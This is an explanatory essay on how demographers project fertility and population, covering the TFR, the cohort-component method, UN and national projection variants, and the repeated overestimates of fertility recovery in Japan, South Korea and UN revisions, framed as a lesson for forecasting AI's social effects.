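# What demography's failed fertility forecasts reveal about forecasting AI's social effects

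## How population projections use fertility forecasts

A population projection is a calculation of how many people of each age and sex a country, or the world, will have in future years if births, deaths and migration follow stated paths. The United Nations has published projections since 1951, and national statistics offices publish their own. According to the Office for National Statistics, the ONS (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions uses the UK's projections when it reviews the state pension age, and the Department for Education uses them to estimate how many pupils to expect. Over long periods, fertility is the most important input. In demography, fertility means how many children people have, not their physical ability to have them. For about half a century, official projections often assumed that low birth rates would rise again, but in many countries they kept falling. Forecasters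 now face a partly similar problem when they try to predict how the use of artificial intelligence (AI) will change work, schooling and family life.

### Measures of fertility

The usual yearly measure of fertility is the total fertility rate (TFR), the number of children a woman would have if her chance of giving birth at each age matched the birth rate for women of that age in a given year. Statisticians divide the births to women of each age by the number of women of that age, then add up the results across the childbearing years. The UK's TFR in 2024 was 1.40, according to the ONS. Because the TFR combines the birth rates of women of different ages in a single year, it doesn't measure how many children any actual woman has over her life.

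Completed cohort fertility describes actual women. It is the average number of children that women born in a given year have had by the end of their childbearing years. In the UK, it was 2.22 for women born in 1945 and 1.90 for those born in 1975. Its drawback is the delay, since some women born in 1995 will still be having children in the late 2030s.

The TFR and completed family size can differ for decades, because the TFR drops while women are postponing births, even if they later have as many children as their mothers did (demographers call this a tempo effect). *New cohort fertility forecasts for the developed world* (Myrskylä, Goldstein and Cheng, 2013) estimated completed family size for 37 developed countries and found that it averaged about 1.8 children in many places where the TFR was 1.5. A forecaster who saw a TFR of 1.5 therefore had reason to expect some recovery. It is less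 clear that younger women will make up the difference. Those born in 1995 have so far had fewer children than earlier cohorts had at comparable ages, and the ONS does not yet know how this will affect their final family size.

Replacement level is the TFR at which each generation replaces itself without migration. Mothers bear about 105 boys for every 100 girls, so a woman needs 2.05 births on average to have one daughter. Because a few daughters die before they can have children, replacement level is slightly higher, at 2.075 in the UK and about 2.1 wherever mortality is low. It is closer to 2.20 for the world as a whole, where more children die young, according to estimates reported in IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

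A TFR below replacement does not immediately shrink a population. As Root, Clark and colleagues explain in *How Do We Know When Fertility Is Too Low?* (2025), large generations born in earlier decades may still be of childbearing age, and immigrants, who tend to be young adults, add to them. Demographers call this delay population momentum. The UK's TFR was already below replacement in 2012, at 1.91, yet the ONS projects that deaths will outnumber births only from mid-2026. A wrong fertility assumption can therefore take a long time to cause a visible error in the projected population total.

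### Projections and forecasts

A projection is a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen. Statistical agencies insist on the difference, and the ONS says more than once that its projections "are not forecasts". *The ONS is too optimistic about the UK’s demographic prospects* (2025), a critique from the Institute for Family Studies think tank, calls this "a distinction without difference", arguing mainly that the two words have the same etymology.

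A projection differs from a forecast in that its arithmetic can be correct even if the assumption behind it turns out to be wrong. But the ONS chooses its fertility assumptions more or less as a forecaster would, by asking a panel of experts what rates they expect and then settling on the scenario it finds most plausible. The glossary in the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) describes the average of its simulated futures as "the most likely outcome". When the ONS projected the family size of girls born in 2025, its spokeswoman said that the results could not be treated as forecasts, but in her next sentence she said they suggested that these girls "will on average go on to have babies later in life", as quoted in Healthcare Management's *Women having children later in life, ONS reveals*.

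Most users treat the central version of an official projection, the medium variant, as the forecast. It seems fair to judge it as one.

### The cohort-component method

Nearly all official projections use the same procedure, the cohort-component method, which the UN Population Division has applied to countries since its 1963 revision. It rests on an identity: the population at the end of a year equals the population at the start, plus births, minus deaths, plus net migration. The demographer works this out separately for each age group, or cohort:

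1. Start with the number of people of each sex at each age, usually from a census.
2. Multiply each group by the share of its members likely to survive the year.
3. Add the people who will move into the country at that age, and subtract those who will leave.
4. Multiply the number of women at each childbearing age by the birth rate for that age. Add up the births, divide them into boys and girls, and take off infant deaths.
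5. Move everyone up one year of age, enter the babies at age zero, and repeat.

Suppose a country has 100,000 women aged 30. If 50 of them die during the year and 1,000 more women of that age arrive than leave, it will have 100,950 women aged 31 a year later. If the birth rate at age 30 is 90 per thousand, these women will have roughly 9,000 babies, about 4,400 of them girls. To project births 30 years later, the demographer multiplies the number of these girls who have survived and stayed by a birth rate for women aged 30.

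A fifty-year projection repeats these steps fifty times, starting each year from the previous year's result. *Don't Panic* (Stevenson, Clark and colleagues, 2025) points out that any difference between the assumed rates and the real ones compounds.

The UN Population Division acknowledges that the method is incomplete on its own, because forecasters must first project fertility, mortality and migration. For fertility, they choose a path for the TFR and usually a long-run level towards which it will eventually move. The UN takes its path from a statistical model of past fertility. The ONS relies on trends and expert judgement, and currently projects that the UK's TFR will fall to 1.38 in 2029 and then rise to 1.42 by 2049.

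### Variants and prediction intervals

One way agencies allow for error in the chosen path is to publish high and low variants beside the medium one. In the UN's high variant, each country's TFR moves to half a child above the medium variant by 2034 and stays that far above it. The low variant does the same in the other direction. The ONS uses a gap of only 0.2, which gives long-term UK rates of 1.22, 1.42 and 1.62. Neither agency attaches a probability to its gap. The ONS warns against reading its variants as upper or lower limits, and the difference between 0.5 and 0.2 suggests that the choice of gap depends a good deal on convention.

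A prediction interval makes a stronger claim than a variant because it is meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 80%. To produce one, the UN Population Division generates 2,000 possible futures for each country, each with its own path of fertility, life expectancy and migration. It runs the cohort-component method on each and reports the ranges that contain the middle 80% and 95% of the results. Anyone can later check whether about four in five outcomes fell inside the 80% intervals, but there is no such check for a variant, which has no stated probability.

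The high and low variants and the 95% interval also behave differently when demographers add countries together. In a chart of world population in the Population Institute's *Beyond 8 Billion* (2025), the variants spread much further apart than the interval. The high variant raises fertility by half a child in every country, but in the simulated futures some countries come out high and others low, so the differences partly cancel. The resulting narrow interval looks reassuring, but it is only as good as the model behind it, and a mistaken assumption shared by all 2,000 futures would not widen it.

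### Why fertility dominates in the long run

Leave out migration and hold mortality steady. Each new generation is then larger or smaller than the one before by the ratio of the TFR to the replacement level, and after *n* generations the ratio applies *n* times:

size of generation *n*, relative to today's = (TFR ÷ replacement level)ⁿ

With a replacement level of 2.1 and no migration, a lasting total fertility rate (TFR) of 1.3 would make each generation about 62% as large as the one before it (1.3 ÷ 2.1). At a TFR of 1.8, it would be about 86% as large.

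| Lasting TFR | After one generation | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 | 86% | 73% | 63% |
| 1.3 | 62% | 38% | 24% |

Neither of the lower rates is unusual. Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024) reports UN figures in which nearly a fifth of all countries and areas, including China, Italy, South Korea and Spain, had a TFR below 1.4. The two rates differ by half a child per woman, the same as the gap between the UN's medium and high variants. If mothers give birth at about thirty on average, three generations take about ninety years, and the new generation is then more than two and a half times as large at the higher rate as at the lower one.

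An error about mortality usually affects a projection less than an error about fertility. In rich countries, most people die after their childbearing years, so if they live longer than projected, they add to the population for a few more years but don't have more children. *The Accuracy of Past Projections*, a chapter in a 2000 National Academies report, compared old UN and World Bank projections with later estimates and found that mistakes about fertility accounted for three to four times as much of the error as mistakes about mortality.

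The same evaluation found that migration explained at least as much of the error in projections for single countries as fertility did. *The evolution of population projections since 1955*, by the UK's fiscal watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), found that net migration was the biggest source of error in most of the UK projections up to 2011 that it examined. Migration also makes more difference than fertility in the current UK projections, which put the population at 72.4 million in mid-2049. The high and low fertility variants change that total by only 1.8 million either way, while the migration variants range from 68.8 to 78.9 million. Fertility has less effect over this period because 25 years is too short for smaller generations to have had many children of their own. According to the National Academies, the part of the error due to migration stays roughly level as projections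 lengthen, while the part due to fertility grows. Migration does not affect the total for the world as a whole.

World projections therefore differ over fertility more than anything else. The United Nations (2024) expects population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), argue that global fertility is probably already below replacement. IntelliNews reports that they expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. Their estimate of the current global TFR, roughly 2.20, is close to the 2.25 in the United Nations' 2024 edition. Most of the thirty-year gap between the peaks therefore seems to come from different expectations about future fertility.

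### People already born and people not yet born

Everyone who will be 20 or older in 2046 is alive in 2026. A forecaster who wants to know how many adults a country will have in twenty years can count them today, and has only deaths and migration left to estimate. The past record bears this out. For people aged roughly 15 to 64, the National Academies found errors of no more than 2% in either direction for major world regions. Children were harder. Projections for Europe and Northern America made fifteen years ahead had 12% too many under-fives, who had all been born after the forecasters finished their work. (They also had 12% too few people over 80, because people lived longer than expected.)

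After about twenty years, errors in projected births begin to cause errors in the projected number of mothers. By the 2060s, most women of prime childbearing age will be people who are not alive today, so the forecaster multiplies an assumed number of women by an assumed birth rate. UN demographers have used the 2024 projections to derive completed fertility for women born as late as 2055, who will turn 45 in 2100 (Gonnella, Kantorova and colleagues, 2025, *Cohort Fertility Measures Derived from Wpp 2024*).

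The historian Nils Gilman argues in *The Future Has No Data* (2026) that women who do not yet exist have no preferences to survey and no behaviour to observe, so a demographer's assumptions about them must come from a theory of how societies change, or from hope or fear. He concludes that projections reaching much beyond a generation are "ideological documents". This conclusion is too strong, because demographers have seventy-odd years of data on how fertility has moved in more than 200 countries, and a regularity in such data is some evidence. But they have no observations showing that unborn women will follow the same pattern. They have to make an assumption about this, and Gilman is right that it has often come from a theory about where modern societies are heading.

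### AI's social effects

AI's social effects are changes in how people work, learn, form relationships and raise families that result from their use of AI. A model's score on a programming test measures what the system can do, not its social effects. If teenagers then lose interest in computer science degrees, that is a social effect.

Some of AI's social effects, like changes in fertility, build up slowly through many private choices that people observe in one another. A couple thinking about a second child can see how many children their friends have, and a student deciding whether to write an essay unaided can see what classmates hand in. Other effects do not follow this pattern. When a company replaces a department with software, a few managers make the decision and the effect shows within months.

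## What official forecasts said and what happened

### The missed baby boom

One of the best-known failed fertility forecasts was too low. By the 1930s the American TFR had dropped to a little over 2, after more than a century of decline. The demographers Warren Thompson and Pascal Whelpton, whose projections the federal government used, expected it to stay low or fall further. On their central assumptions, the US population would stop growing before the end of the century. Instead the TFR climbed after the Second World War to about 3.7 in 1957 and stayed above 3 until the mid-1960s.

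Many forecasters in the late 1940s attributed the rise in births to timing. They thought couples who had put off marriage and children during the Depression and the war were now catching up all at once, so the birth rate would soon drop back. Timing was only part of the explanation, because American women born in the early 1930s went on to have about 3.2 children each, far more than women born a generation earlier. Forty years later, Japanese forecasters also attributed a fall in births to timing.

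Japan had already made a smaller error of the American kind. The country's National Institute of Population and Social Security Research (IPSS), which makes the official projections, reviewed its own record in *将来人口推計の方法と検証* (2011). Between 1955 and 1964, Japanese forecasters extended the steep post-war decline from a TFR of 3.65 in 1950 and assumed that fertility would end up below replacement level. Instead it levelled off close to replacement, and was 2.13 in 1970. From 1969 they therefore assumed that it would stay there. Within a few years it started to fall, as the earlier forecasts had assumed it would, but later than they had expected.

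### Forecasts and outcomes in Japan and South Korea

The table compares official central forecasts for the two countries with what followed. For Japan it uses completed cohort fertility where possible, because postponing births does not distort that measure. The outcomes for Japanese cohorts come from IPSS's *日本の将来推計人口（令和5年推計）* (2023), the institute's latest projection. The figures for women born in 1980 or later include births that the institute had to estimate, and these estimated births make up a large part of the total for women born in 1990.

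| Projection | Central forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1986 | About 2.0 children for women born in 1975 | 1.42 | Too high |
| Japan, 1992 | 1.80 children for women born in 1965 | 1.60 | Too high |
| Japan, 1997 | 1.61 children for women born in 1980 | About 1.46 | Too high |
| Japan, 2002 | 1.39 children for women born in 1985 | About 1.45 | Too low |
| Japan, 2006 | 1.26 children for women born in 1990 | About 1.34 | Too low |
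| Japan, 2017 | TFR of 1.44 in 2065 | 1.14 in 2025 | Too high so far |
| Japan, 2023 | TFR dips to 1.23, then reaches 1.36 by 2070 | 1.14 in 2025 | Too high so far |
| South Korea, 2010-based | TFR of 1.37 in 2022 | 0.78 | Too high |
| South Korea, 2016 | TFR rises from 2017 | 0.98 in 2018 | Too high |
| South Korea, 2019 | TFR reaches a low of 0.86 in 2021 | 0.81 in 2021, 0.72 in 2023 | Too high |
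| South Korea, 2021 | TFR reaches a low of 0.70 in 2024 | Low of 0.72 in 2023, then 0.75 in 2024 | Slightly too low |
| South Korea, 2023 | TFR of 0.65 in 2025 | 0.80 | Too low |

### Japan

Japan's total fertility rate fell from over 2 in 1970 to about 1.3 in the early 2000s. Throughout this period, official forecasters repeatedly called the latest fall temporary and predicted that the rate would rise. *A Stochastic Forecast Model for Japan's Population* (Okita, Pfau and Giang, 2009) cites an analysis by Yamashige that found this pattern in projections made every five years from 1976 to 2001.

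The forecasters had evidence for an upturn in fertility. According to the 2011 review by IPSS, women in their twenties in the mid-1980s were marrying later and having fewer babies than earlier generations, but they were as keen to marry and planned as many children. The institute concluded that longer education was delaying births and that women would have them in their thirties. It therefore kept its assumption of about two children per woman.

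In the 1986 projection this meant a recovery of the TFR to 1.86. Instead, the rate fell from 1.72 in 1986 to 1.51 in 1991, and there were almost 300,000 fewer births in 1991 than forecast, according to the economist Seiritsu Ogura. Ogura (2001), *What Went Wrong with the 1991–92 Official Population Projection of Japan?*, is mainly about the next projection, for which the institute used a more sophisticated method and again forecast a recovery, this time from 1995.

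The method worked on one cohort of women at a time. For first, second and later children separately, the forecasters fitted a curve to the cohort's birth rates by age:

birth rate at age *x* = C × g(*x*)

Here g(*x*) describes timing, or how the births are spread over the ages, and C is the share of women who will ever have a child of that order. For first births, a demographer can find C by counting the mothers among women of 50, but estimating it for women of 29 is much harder. If few of them have had a first child, C may be low, and many will never have one. Or C may be normal and the timing late, so that they will have one at 35. The two curves can look nearly the same up to age 29. The official forecasters decided that the timing was late. They announced that delayed marriage had lowered fertility temporarily and that the effect would end by the mid-1990s.

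Ogura reran the method with three more years of data, up to 1994. The TFR had kept falling, but he found that the results still gave no reason to lower the long-run level of 1.8. For women born in 1965, his estimates for first, second and third children add up to 1.92 per woman. These women are now past childbearing age and had 1.60 children on average, so even the updated estimate was too high by about a third of a child. Ogura also found that for cohorts born after 1960, a single extra year of data could completely change the estimates. In the official projection, women in their late forties would have babies almost as often as women in their late thirties did at the time.

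Ogura concluded that the method failed because it ignored marriage. Nearly all Japanese births are within marriage, usually some years after the wedding, so a forecaster who knows how many 29-year-old women have married already knows a good deal about the births to come. A curve fitted to age alone omits this information. In 1997 the institute moved to a method based on marriage and cut its long-run forecast to 1.6 children per woman. The new figure was closer but still too high. The women born in 1980, to whom it applied, will probably average about 1.46 children, partly because married couples had also begun to have fewer children.

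The 2011 review by IPSS shows that in each projection the institute added the cause of its previous miss. Later marriage reduced births in the late 1980s, so the 1992 projection included it. More women stayed single in the early 1990s, and the 1997 projection included that too. Couples then had fewer children, which the institute allowed for in 2002. In the years after 2002, women in their thirties were not making up for the births they had postponed, and divorce rose, so the institute added both to the 2006 projection. After 2006, women in their thirties did begin to make up for some of those births, just after the institute had stopped expecting them to.

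Japan's 2002 and 2006 projections were both too low for some years, although the 2002 one was at first too high, the usual error. Charts from Japan's health ministry, MHLW (2006), show a projected total fertility rate (TFR) of 1.32 for 2003 and 2004, when the actual rate was 1.29, and of 1.31 for 2005, when the provisional rate was 1.25. The TFR then recovered and reached 1.45 in 2015, above the long-run level of 1.39 in the 2002 projection and well above the 1.26 assumed in 2006. It stayed below the 2006 high variant, which had a long-run level of 1.55 (IPSS, *日本の将来推計人口（平成18年12月推計）*, 2006).

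Since then the forecasters' errors have had a different cause. NLI Research Institute's *出生率は1.36へ低下し、男性の平均寿命は85歳を超える見通し* (2023) notes that the long-run level in the medium variant tends to be close to the TFR in the year from which the projection starts. The 2017 projection started from 1.45 and ended at 1.44, and the 2023 projection started from 1.33 and ended at 1.36. The 2006 projection also fits this pattern. In effect, the forecasters now assume that fertility will eventually be about what it was at the last census, so the rate in a single year can raise or lower the forecast for the next half-century. This is a much weaker assumption than a return to two children, and it would be sensible for a rate that moves up and down.

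But the rate has mostly fallen. In its 2023 projection, the institute expected a modest recovery because it considered the drop in marriages and births during the COVID-19 pandemic temporary. Arab News Japan reported that this drop was expected to keep the TFR below 1.3 until 2028. By 2025 the TFR had fallen for ten years in a row, to 1.14, about where the low variant ends in 2070 (1.13). Births to Japanese nationals fell to 671,236, a level reached about 15 years earlier than anticipated, according to Japan Herald's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*. If the decline continues, women born in 1990 may also finish with fewer children than the table shows, and the 2006 projection would look less pessimistic than it does now.

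### South Korea

South Korean forecasters started from a lower rate and made larger errors. In projections based on 2010 data, Statistics Korea, the national statistics office, put the TFR for 2022 at 1.37 in the medium variant and 1.00 in the low variant. The actual rate was 0.78. The office had expected 450,000 births that year, or 320,000 in the low variant, but there were 246,000, according to The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Low Birthrate and Aging Speed, Overwhelming Among OECD Countries*. Even the low variant overestimated births by 30%.

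The next few projections all showed fertility starting to recover within a few years. In 2016 the office expected the TFR, then 1.18, to rise from the following year, but by 2018 it was below 1. In 2019 the office expected a low of 0.86 in 2021, but the rate that year was 0.81 and still falling. In 2021 the office moved the expected low to 2024 and reduced it to 0.70.

The National Assembly Budget Office, which analyses public finances for the South Korean parliament, criticised this record in 2023. It pointed out that Statistics Korea had assumed a rebound after the low point "in every projection" and that actual rates had fallen short since 2015, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Country with Birth Rate '0.7'... "Youth Population Halved by 2040"*. A rebound here means a lasting rise after a fall below replacement level. The budget office doubted that fertility would recover soon.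 It calculated that if the TFR stayed at 0.7, South Korea would have 1.25 million fewer children under 15 in 2040 than in the official projection.

In December 2023 Statistics Korea lowered its fertility forecast again. It now expected the TFR to fall from 0.72 that year to 0.65 in 2025, The Japan Times (2023) reported. It expected the rate to then rise to 0.68 in 2026, according to TIME, and to 1.08 by 2072. Its worst-case scenario was a rate of 0.59 in 2026, according to KTVZ's *South Korea to see population plummet to 1970s levels, government says*.

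The fall had just ended. The TFR rose from its low of 0.72 in 2023 to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.80 in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, South Korean women had 218,896 babies, 14.3% more than a year earlier and the fastest growth for that period since records began in 1981. The TFR for the third quarter was 0.90, and the full-year rate may reach that level, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026).

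Official forecasters predicted several rises that did not happen and then badly underestimated the one that did. Their critics did no better. The budget office's forecast that fertility would stay at 0.7 was too low within a year, while the Statistics Korea forecast it had objected to, a low of 0.70 in 2024, was off by only one year and 0.02. It is hard to give Statistics Korea much credit for this, though, because an office that forecasts an upturn every two or three years will eventually publish one shortly before an upturn.

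### Why births rose in South Korea

Two common explanations are that the number of women in their early thirties has grown, because the children of South Korea's baby boomers have reached that age, and that couples who postponed weddings during the pandemic have since married.

A larger cohort can produce more births, but it cannot by itself raise the birth rate at any age, because that rate is births divided by the number of women. It therefore explains little or nothing of the rise in the TFR, and few of the extra births. In *Demographic Decomposition of the Recent Rebound in Live Births and Its Implications* (2026), Jihye Lee of the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs (KIHASA) broke down the increase in births to mothers aged 25 to 44, which was 16,292 from 2024 to 2025. Growth in the number of women aged 30 to 34 accounted for 2,281 of these extra births, while higher birth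 rates among women in their thirties accounted for almost 13,800.

Marriage probably matters more, but indirectly. The share of women who are married was still falling in 2024, which by Lee's calculation reduced births by about 8,500 that year. Married women in their thirties more than made up for this, with about 14,500 additional births. Lee thinks the backlog of postponed weddings is part of the reason. Couples often have their first child soon after marrying, so a wave of weddings raises the birth rate among married women even while the share of women who are married falls.

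Until 2025, birth rates by age looked much like this kind of catching up. Between 2020 and 2025, births per 1,000 women fell from 30.6 to 21.2 among those aged 25 to 29 and from 78.9 to 73.1 among those aged 30 to 34, but rose from 42.3 to 52.1 among those aged 35 to 39, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). But in September 2026 the rate for women aged 30 to 34 was 87.4, well above its 2020 level, according to the journalist 김's *1~9월 출생아 14.3% 늘어 역대 최대…서울·경기 주도* (2026). One month is limited evidence, but if the rate stays there, a return to pre-pandemic behaviour would not fully explain it, and the ministry's suggestion that attitudes to having children have become more positive would deserve more weight.

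Marriages have been growing more slowly than births. They rose by 3.4% in the first nine months of 2026 but fell by 0.8% in the third quarter, with a drop of 11.7% in September alone. Some of the September drop is due to the Chuseok holiday, which fell in September in 2026 and in October in 2025. Some couples are also thought to be waiting for a payment to newlyweds that starts in 2027. First marriages still increased over the quarter. Births follow marriages by about two years, so a real slowdown in marriages would show in births around 2028. Lee thinks it is too early to call the increase in births a lasting change, and a TFR of 0.90 would only return South Korea to about its 2019 level.

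### United Nations revisions

The UN publishes projections for every country, so its successive revisions help show whether the pattern is limited to two East Asian statistics offices. On his blog Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy plotted the fertility paths from five revisions between 2010 and 2019 against later data. Finland is a clear case because it keeps good birth records and each revision started close to the true rate. The Finnish TFR fell from 1.86 in 2010 to 1.36 in 2019. In every revision from 2010 to 2017, the UN's demographers projected a rise from the level the rate had reached by then. In 2019 they projected a little more decline and then a recovery.

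Murphy's charts for South Korea, Italy and the United States look similar. The American TFR fell from 1.93 to 1.69 over the same years. The decline seemed to have paused in 2015, and in the next two revisions the projected recovery began from that pause.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Murphy chose his main examples by listing the countries where fertility had fallen most between 2010 and 2019. Even an unbiased forecaster's predictions would look too high in countries chosen this way. The three most populous countries, which he added because of their size, are a fairer test. The UN expected fertility to recover in China and the United States, but it fell, and in India it fell faster than the UN expected. But three countries is a small sample, and one reader of the blog, citing her own research, replied that fertility had fallen less than the UN expected in most of the countries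 where future births will be concentrated.

The UN has since become more cautious. KIHASA's *2026년 인구정책 전망과 과제* reports that the UN, in its 2024 revision, considered a return to 2.1 within thirty years very unlikely for the 24 countries with a TFR of 1.4 or less, including South Korea. That forecast does not rule out a smaller rise.

The UN's projections of world population have also changed. In 2019 it expected 10.9 billion people in 2100 and slow growth after that. In 2022 it expected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the 2080s, as Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) describes. The 2024 figure was similar, at about 10.3 billion. Such a large change in three years, from no peak this century to one in the 2080s, suggests that the distant part of the projection depends heavily on the latest data.

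### The accuracy of world totals

Demographers do have a good record on world population, the number most people care about. In 1958 the UN projected that the world would have 6.28 billion people in 2000. The estimate at the time of the National Academies evaluation was 6.06 billion, so the projection was less than 4% too high after more than forty years. Across all the UN projections for 2000 that the evaluation covered, the average error was 2.8%, and the worst, from 1968, was 7% too high. A similar comparison by Our World in Data, with newer estimates and more target years, found that most projections since 1968 were within 1% to 2% and none was off by more than 5%.

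This accuracy comes partly from errors that cancel out. Suppose a forecaster projects populations of 110 million and 92 million for two countries that turn out to have 100 million each. The average error is 9%, but the projected total of 202 million is only 1% too high. Similarly, in the UN's 1972 projections for the year 2000, the average country error was 18% when the evaluators ignored its direction, and 8% when they let overestimates and underestimates offset each other. For some countries, past forecasts were wrong by more than half.

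Errors can also cancel between age groups. In Europe, the UN projected too many children and too few old people, and these errors partly offset each other. The demographer Nico Keilman documented this pattern in work that Our World in Data summarises. The offset doesn't help a pension planner, who needs to know how many workers there will be for each retired person, because both errors make the future population look younger than it will be.

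The other part of the accuracy is genuine, but it comes from the slow turnover of populations, so it is a poor guide to the accuracy of fertility forecasts. IPSS calculated that Japan's population would have been 138.5 million in 2010 if births had followed the 1986 projection. The actual population was 128.1 million. After a quarter of a century, one of the worst fertility forecasts in the table had led to an error of only 8% in the total, although the 10 million people who were never born would all have been under 25.

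The direction of the errors is harder to excuse, because every one of the UN's projections for 2000 was too high. The evaluators found this somewhat surprising and gave faster falls in fertility as a major reason. The fertility errors were modest, however. In industrial countries, the projected TFR was too high by an average of 1.5% after five years and 4.5% after twenty, which at a TFR of 1.8 is less than a tenth of a child per woman. By comparison, the Korean medium variant for 2022 was 76% too high after about a decade. The evaluation dates from 2000, before the sharp declines in Finland and South Korea, so it cannot show whether the UN has done as well since.

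### The defence that projections are not forecasts

Agencies also reply that projections are not forecasts. IPSS argues that a projection can only extend trends observed up to its starting date, because no scientific method can measure later changes in society or policy in advance.

This is a reasonable defence of the institute's recent work. A forecaster who assumes that things will stay roughly as they are does not claim to foresee a pandemic or a change in how young people feel about marriage. The defence works less well for the projections from 1976 to 1997, when birth rates were falling and the forecasters projected a rise. They were extending the number of children that women said they wanted and that older women had gone on to have, but choosing that trend over the one in birth rates was a judgement about the future. The same applies to Statistics Korea's projections in 2016 and 2019.

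### Which claim of failure survives

Some popular criticisms of demographers are wrong. Demographers have sometimes forecast too few births, as the American baby boom and the latest Korean figures show, and they have not been badly wrong about the size of the world's population. Counting failed projections also overstates the evidence against them, because the misses are not independent. Japan's forecasters missed one long decline several times, which is weaker evidence against them than missing several separate declines would be.

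Between the mid-1970s and about 2020, official forecasters in several low-fertility countries expected the total fertility rate to rise within a few years. When it fell instead, they lowered the starting point of the next forecast but still predicted an upturn. Any single forecast was defensible, and fertility did recover somewhat in Japan after 2005 and South Korea after 2023. But the errors were predictable. If the forecasters had learned all they could from each miss, the next forecast should have been about as likely to be too low as too high. Anyone who had looked at the previous projections in Japan up to 1997, or in South Korea up to 2019, could have guessed that the new one would be too high.

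## How a fertility rebound is built into projection models

Forecasters who overestimate fertility several times in a row may have misjudged each new situation separately, or they may have used a method that projects a rise from low fertility regardless of the latest figures. The United Nations has used such methods for decades. Its demographers publish their rules and equations, so outsiders can find what produces the projected rise and test it on past data.

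### The long-run level before 2010

Until the late 1990s, the UN assumed that fertility in almost every country would eventually fall or rise to the replacement level of 2.1. The Population Reference Bureau (PRB, 2002) gave two reasons this had seemed attractive, neither of which is evidence about how many children people will have. The assumption spared the UN from deciding which countries' populations would shrink, and readers could easily understand a two-child family as a benchmark.

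The assumption that fertility would return to replacement became hard to defend in Europe, where national forecasters did not expect it in their own countries. The UN dropped the assumption in its 1998 revision, and its average fertility target for more developed countries in 2045–2050 fell from 2.06 to 1.82. In 2000 the UN raised that target to 1.92 and the one for less developed countries from 2.06 to 2.17. In *Global Population Projections*, Duncan and Wilson (2004) saw no sign of an upturn in countries with very low fertility and called it "heroic" to assume one.

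Duncan and Wilson were partly right. The UN had expected China's total fertility rate (TFR) to rise from 1.8 to 1.9, and it has since fallen below 1.4. But they also thought the UN's projections, including its figure of 8.27 billion people in 2030, were more likely to be too high than too low, and the world reached roughly that number by 2026. One reason is that fertility in many high-fertility countries, especially in sub-Saharan Africa, fell more slowly than experts had expected (Liu and Raftery, 2018, *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections*).

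*Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (Raftery, Alkema and Gerland, 2014) describes the simple rule the UN was using by its 2008 revision. For a country with high fertility, analysts chose one of three standard curves of decline and held the TFR constant once it reached 1.85. They assumed that every country already below 1.85 would recover to that level at the same speed, with its TFR rising by 0.05 every five years. A country at 1.3 would take 55 years.

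### The three phases of the UN model

In its 2010 revision the UN replaced the rule with a statistical model. Alkema, Raftery and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Projections of the Total Fertility Rate for All Countries*, set out the original version, which divides a country's fertility history into three phases:

1. Before the decline, fertility is high and fairly stable. All countries have left this phase, so forecasters can ignore it.
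2. During the decline, the size of each five-year fall depends on the current TFR. Falls are small at first, largest about halfway down, and small again near replacement level.
3. After the decline, the TFR moves towards a long-run level and then fluctuates around it.

For the second phase, five numbers describe each country's curve. A single country provides at most eleven five-year changes for estimating them, so the model combines its record with the pattern in all the others. At its fastest, fertility falls by about one child per woman every five years on Thailand's estimated curve, and by about 0.4 on India's. Mozambique's decline had only just begun in 2010, so the model relied more on data from other countries and gave a wide range.

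Sharing data this way makes sense for the decline, which demographers have watched in most of the world. They had much less evidence about the third phase, partly because of how the model defines it. A country enters the third phase when its TFR has risen for two five-year periods in a row while below 2. By 2010, according to Raftery and colleagues, 21 countries had done this: 19 in Europe, plus the United States and Singapore. Japan and South Korea also had very low fertility but had not had two such rises, so the data on what happens after a decline came only from countries where fertility had already risen.

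The forecasts included a recovery even for countries whose fertility was still falling. In the original model, the expected fall shrinks to a tenth of its maximum at some TFR between 1 and 2.5, and it is zero below 1. Random variation then eventually produces a rise, which moves the country into the third phase. South Korea's TFR fell below 1 in 2018 and kept falling for five more years.

### The equation for low fertility

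In the third phase, the model calculates the TFR five years ahead as follows:

next TFR = long-run level + ρ × (current TFR − long-run level) + random error

The parameter ρ (rho) is the share of the gap between the current TFR and the long-run level that remains after each five-year step. If ρ is 0.9, a tenth of the remaining gap closes every five years. The random error has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so it usually raises or lowers the rate by no more than a tenth of a child in each five-year period.

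Suppose a country has a TFR of 1.3 and ρ is 0.9. Leaving out the random error, its path depends entirely on the long-run level that the forecaster chooses:

| Long-run level | After 5 years | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.38 | 1.63 | 1.82 | 1.94 |
| 1.5 | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| 1.0 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

Forecasts that assume different long-run fertility levels are hard to tell apart for the first five years. After 50 years, the forecasts with long-run levels of 2.1 and 1.5 differ by almost 0.4 children per woman, nearly as much as the UN's medium and high variants do. A forecast could therefore seem accurate for several years even if its long-run level was badly wrong.

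In the original model, Alkema and colleagues estimated ρ at 0.906 from 52 pairs of consecutive five-year rates in the 20 countries that had recovered by then. They assumed the long-run level, fixing it at 2.1 for every country and citing a general consensus that fertility stays close to replacement after the decline. Fertility had risen in all 20 countries, but only the United States had returned to replacement, from about 1.75 in the mid-1970s.

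The new model therefore brought back the replacement level that the UN had abandoned twelve years earlier. Few users would have noticed, because it projected rises about as slow as those under the old rule. For Italy, which had a TFR of 1.38, the old rule gave 1.74 in 2045–2050 and the model gave 1.76. But the old rule stopped at 1.85, while the model had Italy at 1.97 by the end of the century and still rising.

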